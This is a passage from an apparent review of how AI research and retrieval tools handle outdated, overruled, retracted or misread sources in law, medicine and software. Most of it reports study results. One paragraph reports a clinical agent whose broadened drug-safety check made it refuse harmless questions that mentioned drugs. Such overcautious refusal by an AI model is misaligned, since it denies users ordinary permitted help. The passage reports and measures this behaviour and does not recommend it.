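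Legal experts would have more work building the database in some countries than in others. France publishes every version of its tax articles with start and end dates, so Cymbler and colleagues did not need a detailed model of the law. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions, so Prior and colleagues relied on a private website. A system restricted to its database also has to decline questions that an ordinary search system would at least attempt.

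The design cannot settle which law applies when a new law changes an old one only by implication. Suppose a new Student Housing Act lets universities take a whole term's rent as a deposit and never mentions section 12. A lawyer may argue that section 12 no longer applies to student flats, but no official act expressly makes that change, so the database has no event to record. De Martim argues that the system should not infer the repeal, but should wait until a court or another authority recognises the change, or flag the point for a lawyer. Flagging it still requires somebody to notice the conflict first.

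Courts create the same difficulty when they adopt reasoning incompatible with an earlier decision without overruling it. Two courts may also interpret one provision in opposite ways at the same time, so a database that allows only one valid reading per provision would misstate the law. De Martim leaves both problems to future research.

Finding such conflicts by machine is hard partly because they are rare. Building the overruled-claims category of *CaseFacts* (2026), a legal fact-checking benchmark, required searching court rulings for contradictions. A standard contradiction-detection model produced unusable output. Among the 199,203 pairs of claims in the final search, only 1,946, or about 1%, contradicted each other. At that rate, a checker that found every conflict but wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs would raise about as many false alarms as correct ones.

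### Whether models recognise an overruling

Explicit overruling ought to be easier. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later opinion expressly overrules the earlier one. The models received the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words. They had to say first which case it overruled, then whether it overruled a named case, and finally whether the older case had overruled the newer one, which is impossible.

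Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the overruled case 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. The other three models did much worse. When the question named the case, GPT-5 confirmed the overruling 75% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 42%. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times, so it often declined to confirm an overruling that it could identify when asked an open question. GPT-5 rarely abstained, but it wrongly denied 55 overrulings. A wrong denial is more dangerous than an abstention, since a lawyer could take it as permission to cite the case. Both models answered the impossible question correctly every time, so simple confusion about dates does not explain their errors.

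GPT-5 found the overruled case in 82% of opinions issued since 1954 but in only 35% of those issued before 1882. The older group has just 17 cases, but GPT-5 also did worse on opinions from the years in between than on the recent ones. Some errors occurred when an opinion overruled several cases and a model named only one.

All five models date from 2025, and current ones probably read long opinions better. But the test is easier than real research because each model was given the overruling opinion, whereas a researcher who finds an old case first has to discover that such an opinion exists. Zhang and colleagues also left out decisions that later courts had only limited or criticised. They included no pairs in which a later opinion merely discusses an earlier one, so the results don't measure how often a model would invent an overruling, as Westlaw's tool did with *Millbrook*.

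### Whether a citator helps

Citators mark weakened or overturned precedents with signals such as coloured flags. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests whether language models can classify how a later case treats an earlier one, which these signals depend on.

Both large vendors owned a citator when the Stanford researchers tested their tools, yet both tools relied on inapplicable authority. As with *Reynolds*, checking *Lopez* shows only that the case is valid, because the overturned rule comes from *Arturo D.* Westlaw's filter seems to have caught some overruled cases, but only after the tool had written sentences that relied on them. A better check would cover every case an answer names or relies on, and if a case had a red flag, the tool would withdraw or rewrite the sentence.

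An agent could run such checks while it researches. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes an agent that verifies citations in legal briefs. It looks up each citation in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, then tries a broader search there, and turns to the web if that fails. This catches invented cases, but overruled cases are in the database too, so finding an opinion doesn't show that it is still good law.

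Agents can sometimes discover an overruling without a citator by reading later cases. The agents that Drozdov and colleagues tested did about as well on questions about whether a rule was still good law as on other questions, though they failed most questions of both kinds. No public test appears to compare the same agent with and without a citator, so we don't know how much a citator helps.

The New Jersey public defenders rely on alerts about overturned cases. The internal documents in their search engine include these alerts, so a search on the subject can bring up the alert along with old briefs. Such notes may help models as well as lawyers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work by Ahmed and colleagues in which larger models handled outdated documents better if the text explicitly stated when the old evidence had stopped applying.

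## Whether medical and technical tools can tell which source is current

Medical guidance can change quickly. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, has an article on each condition, which the publisher revises as evidence arrives. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, compared copies of its American articles from December 2025 and September 2026. The publisher had revised 283 of the 354 articles in those nine months. The clinical advice had changed in substance in 140 articles, about 40% of the collection. Each article contains many recommendations, so most of the advice on any one condition may have stayed the same.

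A professional society may replace a guideline. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Korea's obesity guidelines, which changed as new drugs became available. A treatment that suited a patient under the 2018 edition may no longer be recommended in the 2024 edition. A journal may retract a paper while copies of it stay online, or a regulator may add a warning to a drug's label. A current source can also be wrong for the patient. An adult dose may harm a child or someone whose kidneys clear the drug slowly, and the usual first treatment in the United States may differ from the one in Britain.

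### Replaced guidelines

Bergamaschi's team, mostly at Google, turned changes in BMJ Best Practice into 630 patient cases in which the right plan depends on the new edition. They also wrote 731 cases on points where the American and international editions disagree, each with one correct plan for the United States and another for elsewhere. Seven of Google's Gemini models wrote management plans, and one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded all the plans, including its own. On a separate set of 200 cases, its marks matched doctors' marks 89% of the time. The table shows the average share of plans that followed the right edition, with some figures calculated from the published gains.

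| What the models received | Recently changed advice | American version of a case | International version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 70.9% | 69.2% | 58.1% |
| Web search results | 75.5% | 68.8% | 62.3% |
| The right edition | 85.9% | 82.4% | 77.0% |

Web search closed less than a third of the performance gap between models with no source and models with the right one. When the researchers supplied an outdated edition or one for the wrong region, all seven models did worse than with no source. A tool that finds an old guideline can therefore leave a doctor worse off than one that finds nothing. The searches ran in a single batch, so an agent that searched again might have done better.

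Guan and colleagues tested search agents on real guideline revisions. They used a language model to find successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about what had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the old one, two wrong answers that appear in neither guideline, and "I don't know".

Without search, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the old one 15% and one of the other two wrong answers 3%. The old recommendation made up 84% of its wrong choices, compared with the third expected if errors were random. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model that made far more arbitrary mistakes, the share was 64%.

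GPT-5 gained 5.6 percentage points with one set of search tools, ToolUniverse, and lost 3.2 with another, Biomni. For GPT-4.1, the change was about one point in either direction. In one failure that Guan and colleagues attribute to conflicting sources, the agent found the right guideline in a medical database, then ran a web search that returned other documents, and answered wrongly.

When a question named the older guideline and asked what it had recommended, the models were between a quarter and just over half as accurate as they were on current guidance. Someone reviewing a patient's treatment from 2018 needs the 2018 advice, just as the lawyer in the tenancy example needed the deposit limit on record at the time. Search helped more on these questions, raising GPT-5's score from 38% to 52% with ToolUniverse.

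Deleting old guidelines would make such reviews impossible. *ARCagent* (2026), which describes a system for questions about chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), recommends keeping every version in the collection and having the search flag disagreements between them. An ordinary search returns the most relevant passage without flagging disagreements. Kim and colleagues found that few retrieved medical passages were relevant, and a relevant passage may still come from a replaced edition. The Gemini models readily followed old editions, so the flag would have to reach the model along with the text.

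### The wrong country or the wrong patient

Without a source, the Gemini models scored 11 points lower on the international version of a case than on the American one. Bergamaschi and colleagues noticed that the models could use British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, while still applying American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. A British doctor could easily mistake such an answer for local advice. Supplying the right edition roughly halved the gap.

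OpenEvidence, a search product for clinicians, has the same problem. *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence* reports that it handles over a million queries a day. In a small trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), eleven clinicians in six countries asked it about ten common conditions, stating their hospital and country in every prompt. They gave its accuracy one of the top two marks in 88% of 80 ratings. But its references were mostly American, with none from the Global South, and it did not list malaria as a possible diagnosis for a child with a fever in Kenya.

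Clinicians in the United States also rated the management plans as closer to their guidelines than clinicians elsewhere did. That comparison is weak because only three of the eleven clinicians worked in the United States and the raters were the study's authors. The missing malaria diagnosis is better evidence because anyone can confirm it by reading the answer. Such an omission can make an answer unsafe where the patient lives, even if every statement in it is true.

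Overall rankings of OpenEvidence don't show how often it cites guidelines that have been replaced. *Battle of the Bots* ranked it among the best of 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. Benjamin and colleagues cite two comparisons of OpenEvidence with leading general models, both using queries from the United States, that reached opposite conclusions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which used data supplied by OpenEvidence, had clinicians compare answers on accuracy, usefulness, source quality, verifiability and completeness. A product can do well on all five measures and still occasionally cite replaced guidelines.

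Matching advice to a patient requires facts that no guideline contains. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's clinical agent checks drugs against the patient's condition. In their example, a user asks for a translation of instructions to take loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Loperamide is unsafe in diarrhoea with fever, so a faithful translation would be dangerous, and the agent has to refuse or add a warning. The check relies on a short list of known dangers, such as ACE inhibitors (blood pressure drugs) in pregnancy. When the developers applied it to every task rather than only to prescriptions and similar documents, the agent refused harmless questions that mentioned drugs, and its score fell by 13.8 points in a trial of 50 cases.

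They also cite a 2025 evaluation of medication safety in Britain's National Health Service, in which a language model detected every case with a problem but fully resolved only 46.9%. The model's main fault was applying guidelines rigidly without regard to the patient. There is less evidence on kidney function and changed drug labels. A tool would have to check the dose against the patient's latest kidney test results and the current drug label.

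### Retracted papers

A retraction should be the easiest change for a machine to detect, because journals announce retractions and public databases list them. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles in the summer of 2025. For each article, they asked two questions about its topic, then asked for a summary, then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

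ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, all products for researchers, did not get all five right for any article. When users asked about the topic without hinting at a problem, the tools cited between 2 and 8 of the 15 articles without a warning. The researchers tested OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health care, and found it good at topic overviews but poor at identifying retracted articles.

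Surprisingly, the specialist tools did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them search fixed databases that their makers do not regularly update from PubMed, the main index of medical research, or from CrossMark, a service that shows whether a publisher has corrected or withdrawn an article. If so, a better model would not help until someone updated the databases.

A tool may use few retracted papers without recognising that they were retracted. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test of 93 questions, each built around a retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek only once. But ChatGPT-4o was also the best at working out which paper a question was about. DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers mainly because it rarely found them.

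Language models are poor at recognizing retracted articles without looking them up. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly said that between 82% and 88% of the articles had not been retracted, and when they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. They rarely made the opposite mistake, with 55 false alarms in a set of 34,070 sound articles.

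*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well a research system avoids retracted work:

$$R_a = 1-\frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{all citations used as support})}$$

An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them retracted, scores 0.95. Because retractions are rare, a system that never checks for them may still average about 0.998 across the whole literature. A high average is therefore weak evidence that a system checks for retractions, and the score is informative only on disputed or fraud-prone subjects, where retracted papers cluster. The paper also cites an experiment in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers without mentioning the retractions or other problems in any report.

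### Library versions and deprecated functions

Programs depend on libraries, collections of ready-made code that their developers keep revising. A new release may rename a function, change its settings or mark it as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it even though it may still work for years. Many projects stay on an old release because upgrading takes a lot of work, so the newest documentation is the wrong source for them.

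*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 coding problems that each specify a library version, and the resulting code is tested by running it. One problem requires version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn, which uses the settings `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead of the older `bw`, but GPT-4o-mini used `bw`. The best models of early 2025 solved between 48% and 51% of the problems without help. The library versions were released between 2014 and 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training, and the difficulty was in not confusing one version with another.

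Documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%, a smaller gain than one might expect. The best result, from Claude 4 Sonnet, was 59.4%. However, the search placed only about half of the relevant documents in its top three results, so the test is weaker evidence of how much the right pages would have helped.

Later experiments put the right pages directly in the prompt. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 library changes too recent to be in their models' training data, and gave eleven older or smaller models a short description of each. On average, 75% of the resulting programs used the new function or setting, and only 43% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Asking the models to reason first, or to check their code afterwards, added about 11 points. Programs that failed to adopt a change more often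 left out the new function (42% of cases) than used the old one (16%), so the use of outdated code was only part of the problem.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three scientific libraries. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points when the models were given a description of the required function from its documentation, with the name removed. Adding a version number, such as "version 1.8", brought no measurable gain, so the label did not help the models recall what that version contained. Even the two strongest models scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones.

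These models worked without tools, whereas a coding agent could look up the installed version. Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. If it recalls an old function that still runs, no error message prompts it to check.

*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues, 2026) compares documentation with the library's own source code, using 316 tasks run under older and newer versions of the same libraries. The table shows how often the first attempt passed every test.

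| What the model received | GPT-OSS-120B, older versions | GPT-OSS-120B, newer versions | Kimi-K2.5, older versions | Kimi-K2.5, newer versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 26.7% | 36.8% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Library name and version | 28.6% | 36.1% | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| Official documentation | 30.8% | 38.0% | 35.6% | 40.4% |
| Source code of the installed library | 33.0% | 39.1% | 37.7% | 46.3% |

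Without documentation or source code to consult, both models scored about ten percentage points lower on the older versions. Documentation gave small gains in three of the four comparisons and a small loss in the other, while source code gave the best results in all four. The installed code can't be out of date, because it is the code that will run. But the researchers' system also planned its answer before retrieving anything, which may account for some of the advantage. One percentage point is also only about three tasks.

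Most of the failures also had little to do with finding a function. When models were given only the task, 413 of 737 failed runs ended in an assertion error, which usually means the program ran but produced the wrong result. Adding source code cut failed runs to 676 but left the number of assertion errors almost unchanged, at 420. Low scores on such benchmarks therefore overstate how often models confuse versions. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) reports that models can do worse with successfully retrieved documentation than with the same knowledge supplied directly, partly because of distracting examples.

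Code that uses an outdated function can still pass every test. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored answers in two ways, once accepting deprecated functions that still work and once accepting only current ones. On tasks that involved moving code between versions, the best model scored 80.5% when deprecated functions were accepted and 50.0% when they were not. About three in ten of its answers therefore ran correctly but used a function that the function's developers had told programmers to stop using.

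### Editions of technical standards

Building codes, maintenance manuals and telecom specifications also exist in several editions, but there is little evidence on how retrieval systems handle them. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) reports the closest test, which used 100 questions about 34 technical documents with more than one version. An ordinary RAG system answered 58% correctly, and one that links related passages in a graph answered 64%. The paper's own system, which records the order of the versions and what changed between them, answered 90% correctly.

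Some questions were about changes between versions that were not noted in the documents. The ordinary systems answered at most 10% of these correctly and VersionRAG 60%, presumably because it had compared the versions in advance. VersionRAG's developers also wrote the test. It has only 100 questions, but a gap of 26 points or more across them is still unlikely to be chance.

It is uncertain how far this result extends to engineering work. The edition of a building code that governs a house may depend on when the owner got a permit. The right maintenance procedure for an aircraft may depend on its serial number and earlier modifications. Edition numbers make an edition easy to look up, but the facts that determine the right one are in a permit file or a maintenance log, which the search may not cover.

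### Do better signals mean fewer errors?

Each field gives a retrieval system some sign that a source no longer applies, and each sign has gaps.

| Field | Signal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The code fails when run against the installed version | Deprecated functions that still work |
| Law | A citator flags the case | An overruled rule quoted in a case that is still valid |
| Medicine | A retraction notice, or a new edition of a guideline | Advice for another country or kind of patient |
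| Engineering | An edition number and date | Which edition the job requires |

No study compares these fields directly, so any ranking of them is an inference, and it can't be based on the published scores. Software has the clearest signal, yet the best models failed about half of the GitChameleon problems, while models given the right version of French tax law answered 98% of questions correctly. But writing a working function is harder than copying a tax rate out of a statute. Both sets of researchers also chose questions where versions differ, so neither figure shows how often such errors occur in ordinary work.

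Comparisons within a single field are more informative. When models in the GitChameleon study saw the error message from one failed test and tried again, their success on the remaining tests generally rose by 10 to 20 points. Letting agents run their code before answering helped in eight of nine combinations of model and search tool. The documents stayed the same in these experiments, so the improvement came from using the feedback from running the code.

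Tools can rely on invalid sources even when warnings about them exist. Retraction notices were public when the three research products failed on all 15 articles, and both large legal publishers owned citators when their tools relied on overruled law. Warnings probably reduce errors when the system has to see them before answering, as a programmer sees an error message, and do little when checking is optional.

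On that reading, retractions are medicine's easiest problem to fix, because a program could look up every cited paper in Retraction Watch's database before showing the answer. Replaced guidelines are harder, because Guan and colleagues had to search more than 23,000 articles with a language model to learn which guideline had replaced which, and they acknowledge that their record is incomplete. Until somebody maintains such a record, a tool that finds an old guideline may have nothing to check it against.

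## Whether models misread the sources they find

A tool can find a current source that governs the question and still misreport it. In the Stanford test, reasoning errors contributed to more of Westlaw's hallucinations than failed searches did. Magesh and colleagues compared some faulty answers with their sources, and these comparisons often show where the meaning changed.

### How an answer departs from its source

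Sometimes a tool reverses what a court decided. *Robers v. United States* (2014) concerned how much a fraudster owes after a bank takes back a house bought with a fraudulent mortgage. If the house counts as part of what the bank lost, its value when the bank takes it back reduces what the fraudster owes, even if the bank later sells it for less. Westlaw's tool answered that the house does count and that the Supreme Court had established this in *Robers*. Robers had argued for that reading, but the Court rejected it because the banks had lost money.

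Two of the other rulings that Westlaw's tool got backwards show how this can happen. In *Chizmar v. Mackie*, the Alaska Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider damages for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California appeals court rejected a finding that a ban on running a grocery store was unenforceable. In both cases the tool reported the trial court's ruling, which the higher court had reversed. An appeal judgment has to describe the decision under appeal as well as its own, so the reader has to keep track of which ruling stands.

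Tools also attribute a party's words or actions to the court. *Bragg v. Linden Research* was a dispute over the online game Second Life. According to Westlaw's tool, the court "recognized participants' full intellectual property protection" for the digital content they created or owned. In the judgment, most of the same words describe Linden, the game's maker and the defendant, which had announced that it would recognise such protection.

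In *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock*, the defendant argued that a section of the federal criminal code was unconstitutional, and the Tenth Circuit rejected the argument. Westlaw's tool reported that the court had recognised the whole section as unconstitutional. The judgment also discussed a Supreme Court decision against one use of one subsection, and the tool seems to have combined that narrow ruling with the defendant's broad claim. In another answer, the tool attributed a quotation about deadlines to the federal bankruptcy rules, which don't contain it. Magesh and colleagues trace the statement to a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the search had returned.

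Some answers are misleading without contradicting the cited passage. Lexis+ AI correctly stated the offence and its grade, drawing on the facts and analysis in *Byrd v. State*, but left out that the court had struck down the Missouri ban on sleeping on state land.

Dropping a condition can also turn a true statement into a false one. Courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for statements by people who believe they are about to die. The federal rule on these dying declarations covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases, so a prosecutor could not rely on it in a robbery trial. Ask Practical Law AI answered that prosecutors commonly use the rule in homicide cases but that it could in theory apply to any case.

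The same tool was also asked when people can sue the United States over deliberate wrongs by federal officers. It answered that they can sue only if the officers were carrying out a search, seizure or arrest at the time. The practice guide it cited expressly rejects this limit, based on a Supreme Court decision. A prisoner assaulted by guards might conclude from the answer that they could not sue.

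### Misread text and missing text

These errors could occur because the model misread a complete text or because it never received the words it needed. *Bragg* is a clear case of misreading, because the passage the tool cited names Linden as the party making the announcement. *Byrd* is harder to classify, because the search may have given the model only the paragraph describing the ban, which doesn't include the outcome.

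Outsiders usually can't tell whether the model received inadequate excerpts or misread good ones, because they can't see the excerpts. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a case about Tax Court deadlines. Magesh and colleagues could not determine whether the excerpt had omitted the statute's name or the model had ignored it. Retrieval and reading can also both fail in one answer. When asked about the equity clean-up doctrine, Lexis+ AI described the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a court refuses to help a claimant who has acted unfairly, and cited a case that discusses only clean hands. The search had probably matched the word "clean", and the model then presented the text it found as a description of equity clean-up.

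In Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution, the sub-item that lists religious bodies has no verb that forbids or permits anything, because the ban on taxing them is in the text above it. De Martim calls the result of separating the sub-item from that text "decontextualized normativity" and warns that a fragment can suggest a nonexistent rule or hide an existing condition.

If a user asks whether a city may tax a temple's charity and the search returns only that sub-item, the model has to supply the rule itself. It would probably get this one right, since the exemption is well known in Brazil, and its citation would look correct. With an obscure list in a municipal code, it would have to guess whether the listed bodies were exempt from a charge or subject to it. Even with the opening clause, a model could answer that all of a church's income is exempt if the search missed paragraph 4 of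 Article 150, which restricts the exemption to property, income and services connected with the bodies' essential purposes.

An excerpt can also leave it unclear who is speaking. One paragraph that Stammbach and colleagues print from their collection of legal documents describes an unlawfully prolonged police stop and concludes that "all of the evidence must be suppressed". It reads like a court's ruling, but it comes from a defence brief. The public defenders' search engine shows the document's title and filing date beside each paragraph, so a lawyer can see that this is one side's argument. A system that passed only the paragraph to a model could cause the same error as in *Bragg*, but this time because of the missing context rather than a fault in the model.

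A better model should make fewer mistakes like the one in *Bragg*, but it can recover a missing clause only if it detects the gap and can open the rest of the document.

### Whether medical citations support the claims

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) is the largest early test of medical citations. It introduced SourceCheckup, an automated checker that splits an answer into statements and uses GPT-4 to judge whether the cited sources support each one. The test covered five leading models, 1,200 generated questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between about 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

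Those figures count whole answers, so one weak citation fails an otherwise sound answer. If an answer makes ten statements and each independently has a 7% chance of lacking support, about half of all answers fail. At 20%, about 90% fail. Mistakes by the checker, GPT-4, add up in the same way. It agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. If it wrongly rejected even 5% of good statements, it would fail about 40% of perfect ten-statement answers, although the faults it overlooked would lower the measured failure rate.

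A lack of support also doesn't prove that the model misread a source. Some models in such tests write references from memory and cite pages they never opened, and a true statement can have an unsuitable source. But *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an October 2026 paper on health misinformation, notes that SourceCheckup found incompletely supported answers from retrieval-augmented models too, even when the links worked. The paper separates the question of whether a cited source exists, which is usually the only one a list of links answers, from whether the source supports the claim and whether it suits the patient's circumstances.

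In a later study from Munich, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026), Vladika, Domres and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 215 questions using medical guidelines. Medically trained evaluators judged the 1,825 individual claims in those answers. Depending on the question set, 0% to 2% of the claims were hallucinated and another 1% to 5% were inaccurate.

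The worst results came from 40 real cases that a hospital's tumour board, a panel of cancer specialists, had discussed. In those cases the two rates came to about 6%, and an answer contained 13 facts on average. If the errors were spread evenly, more than half of the answers would have contained at least one. The low rate per fact is therefore compatible with the high rates that SourceCheckup reported for whole answers, although the two studies used different models and tests. But the Munich figures don't separate misreading from failed searches, because the same system also chose the passages.

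### Tests that supply the document

A test can exclude search by giving the model the document. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, does this in its hallucination leaderboard. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and technology. Vectara instructs the models not to infer anything or use outside knowledge. Its own detection program scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

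When the company launched this version in late 2025, the best model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model with a rate of 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 also exceeded 10%. On this test, some of the most capable models were less faithful to their sources than much weaker ones.

The ranking may partly reflect style. A model that copies and shortens sentences is unlikely to be marked down, whereas one that draws a conclusion can be marked down even if the conclusion is correct. A lawyer who asks whether a rule covers a client needs the model to draw a conclusion. The test also doesn't penalise omissions in themselves, since every summary has to leave out at least four-fifths of the text. In a chip manual, one of Vectara's examples of a difficult article, two pins select the Ethernet mode if the chip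 starts up in a certain way. A summary that left out this whole instruction would pass, although an engineer might need it.

FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) contains 1,719 requests, each with a document, and requires answers that are useful as well as faithful to the document. Several AI judges first disqualify responses that don't adequately address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) added an extended second version of the test and three companion tests. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro when searching the web and 35% fewer when answering from memory, but it did not report a gain on grounding.

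In March 2026, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.2%, while the best score on the companion search test was 85.6%. Models probably score lower on the grounding test, even though they are given the document, because a response may run to several paragraphs and fails if any claim lacks support, while a search question needs only a short answer. Developers have released stronger models since then, so both scores probably understate what current systems can do.

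These tests show that some errors remain even when a model has the whole text. They don't measure how often a model would misreport a judgment, because most of the documents are not judgments and few of the tasks require separating a court's decision from a party's argument. Under their scoring, a careful grader would catch the error in *Bragg* but could pass the answer based on *Byrd*, since every statement about the ban was in the supplied text.

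### Whole documents and required quotations

Giving the model the whole document would restore the missing half of *Byrd* and the opening clause of Article 150, but it would also give the model more to misread. Vectara found that hallucination rates generally rose with article length and were consistently higher for complex articles. Even with complete Supreme Court opinions, the best models in Zhang and colleagues' test failed to identify the overruled case about a quarter of the time. Whole documents can therefore supply a missing clause, but we can't expect them to stop a model from confusing the speakers in a judgment.

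A statute's numbering shows which clause governs which item, so a developer can attach to each passage the headings and clauses that govern it, as the research system STARA does. This is harder with judgments, because no numbering marks where a judge stops describing an argument and starts accepting it.

Another proposal is to make the model quote the words it relies on. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and the reader can compare it with the claim. This would have exposed the error about dying declarations, because the text of the rule limits it to homicide prosecutions and civil cases. It would also have made the *Robers* answer hard to defend, since the Court wrote that the phrase does not refer to the collateral.

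A quotation can still mislead if it starts in the wrong place. Westlaw's claim about *Bragg* already reproduced words from the judgment almost exactly, and a program searching for those words would have approved it. To avoid this error, the model would have to quote the full sentence, including its subject. In *Byrd*, even an accurate full sentence describing the ban would omit that the court struck it down. No one appears to have published measurements of how much requiring quotations reduces errors in legal or medical answers, so the case for requiring them rests on examples like these.

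### Checking each claim

Claim checking has measured effects. The system that Vladika and colleagues built first answers a question from seven guideline passages. It then splits the answer into claims that can be verified separately, such as that a certain drug suits a certain type of breast cancer. For each claim, it searches the guidelines again, checks the claim against the new passages, and rewrites it if it is false. After up to three rounds, it writes a corrected answer. In the main experiment, GPT-4o did all of these steps, so the model was checking its own answers.

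| | Questions used to tune the system | Cancer test questions | Tumour board cases | Neurology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Wrong facts that the check caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Flagged facts that really were wrong | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The check did more good than harm on every set, but it missed about half of the wrong facts outside the questions used for tuning. The paper's abstract gives a hallucination detection rate of 80%, but in the detailed results the rate was 50% on the tuning questions, 38% on the cancer test questions and 25% on the tumour board cases. The 80% is close to the 78% of all wrong facts, not just hallucinations, that the system caught on the tuning questions, the most favourable setting.

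The paper reports a balanced accuracy of 74% on the cancer test questions, even though the checker missed more than half of the wrong facts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong facts caught (47%) and the share of correct facts left alone (100%).

The 50% improvement on tumour board cases, where 20 answers got better and three got worse, is encouraging because these were real patients' cases. However, a single evaluator, supervised by one of the researchers, judged those answers. Four doctors who didn't know one another's verdicts judged the cancer test questions, where six of 60 answers improved.

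Adding worked examples to such a checker's instructions can make it catch more errors, but also flag more correct facts. With no examples, it caught 44% of the wrong facts on the tuning questions, and 95% of the facts it flagged were wrong. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of the facts it flagged were wrong. Vladika and colleagues chose the second setting because the rewriting stage could dismiss false alarms. It usually did, though on the tumour board cases it turned 17% of the wrongly flagged facts into false ones.

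Checking also helped models other than GPT-4o. On a separate benchmark of 135 questions about 20 patient cases, it significantly improved the answers of all 16 models tested, as graded by GPT-4o. Smaller models tended to gain more, but OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, also improved and finished with the highest score.

Searching again for each fact worked better than reusing the passages behind the original answer. This matters for errors caused by fragments, because a checker given only the original fragment will accept any claim that follows from it. A new search on the Missouri ban might return the paragraph where the court struck it down. But it might equally return the description of the ban again, and the checker would then mark the claim as true.

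## Whether models and their users trust retrieved text too much

Checking an answer against its source doesn't help if the source is wrong or doesn't answer the question. Suppose a doctor asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for an agitated adult, and the right answer is 30 mg. A retrieved page might wrongly give 45 mg, and the model might repeat it even though it would have answered correctly from memory. The retrieved pages might discuss the drug without giving a maximum, and the model might state one anyway. Or a page might correctly give 30 mg, and the model might answer 20 mg from memory. The remedies for these errors conflict, because a model trained to distrust retrieved pages will reject more wrong doses but probably more right ones too.

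### When retrieval raises accuracy

A simple formula illustrates how these errors balance, though it is not an experimental result. Let $p$ be the share of questions the model answers correctly without retrieval, and $c$ the chance that the retrieved passage is right. When a passage contradicts the model's own answer, the model follows it at rate $b$ if the passage is right and at rate $a$ if it is wrong. Assume that all of these are independent.

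If the passage is right, the model answers correctly when it already had the answer or when it follows the passage. If the passage is wrong, the model answers correctly only when it had the answer and keeps to it. So

$$\text{accuracy with retrieval}=c\,[\,p+b(1-p)\,]+(1-c)\,p\,(1-a)$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the change that retrieval makes:

$$\text{change}=cb(1-p)-(1-c)ap$$

Retrieval corrects some of a model's errors but also spoils some of its right answers. Suppose the retrieved passage is right 80% of the time, and the model follows 70% of the passages that contradict it, whether or not they are right. A model that scores 60% unaided gains 22.4 points from corrected errors and loses 8.4 from spoiled answers, so retrieval raises its score by 14 points. A model that scores 90% unaided has fewer errors to correct, so it gains only 5.6 points and loses 12.6, and retrieval lowers its score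 by 7 points.

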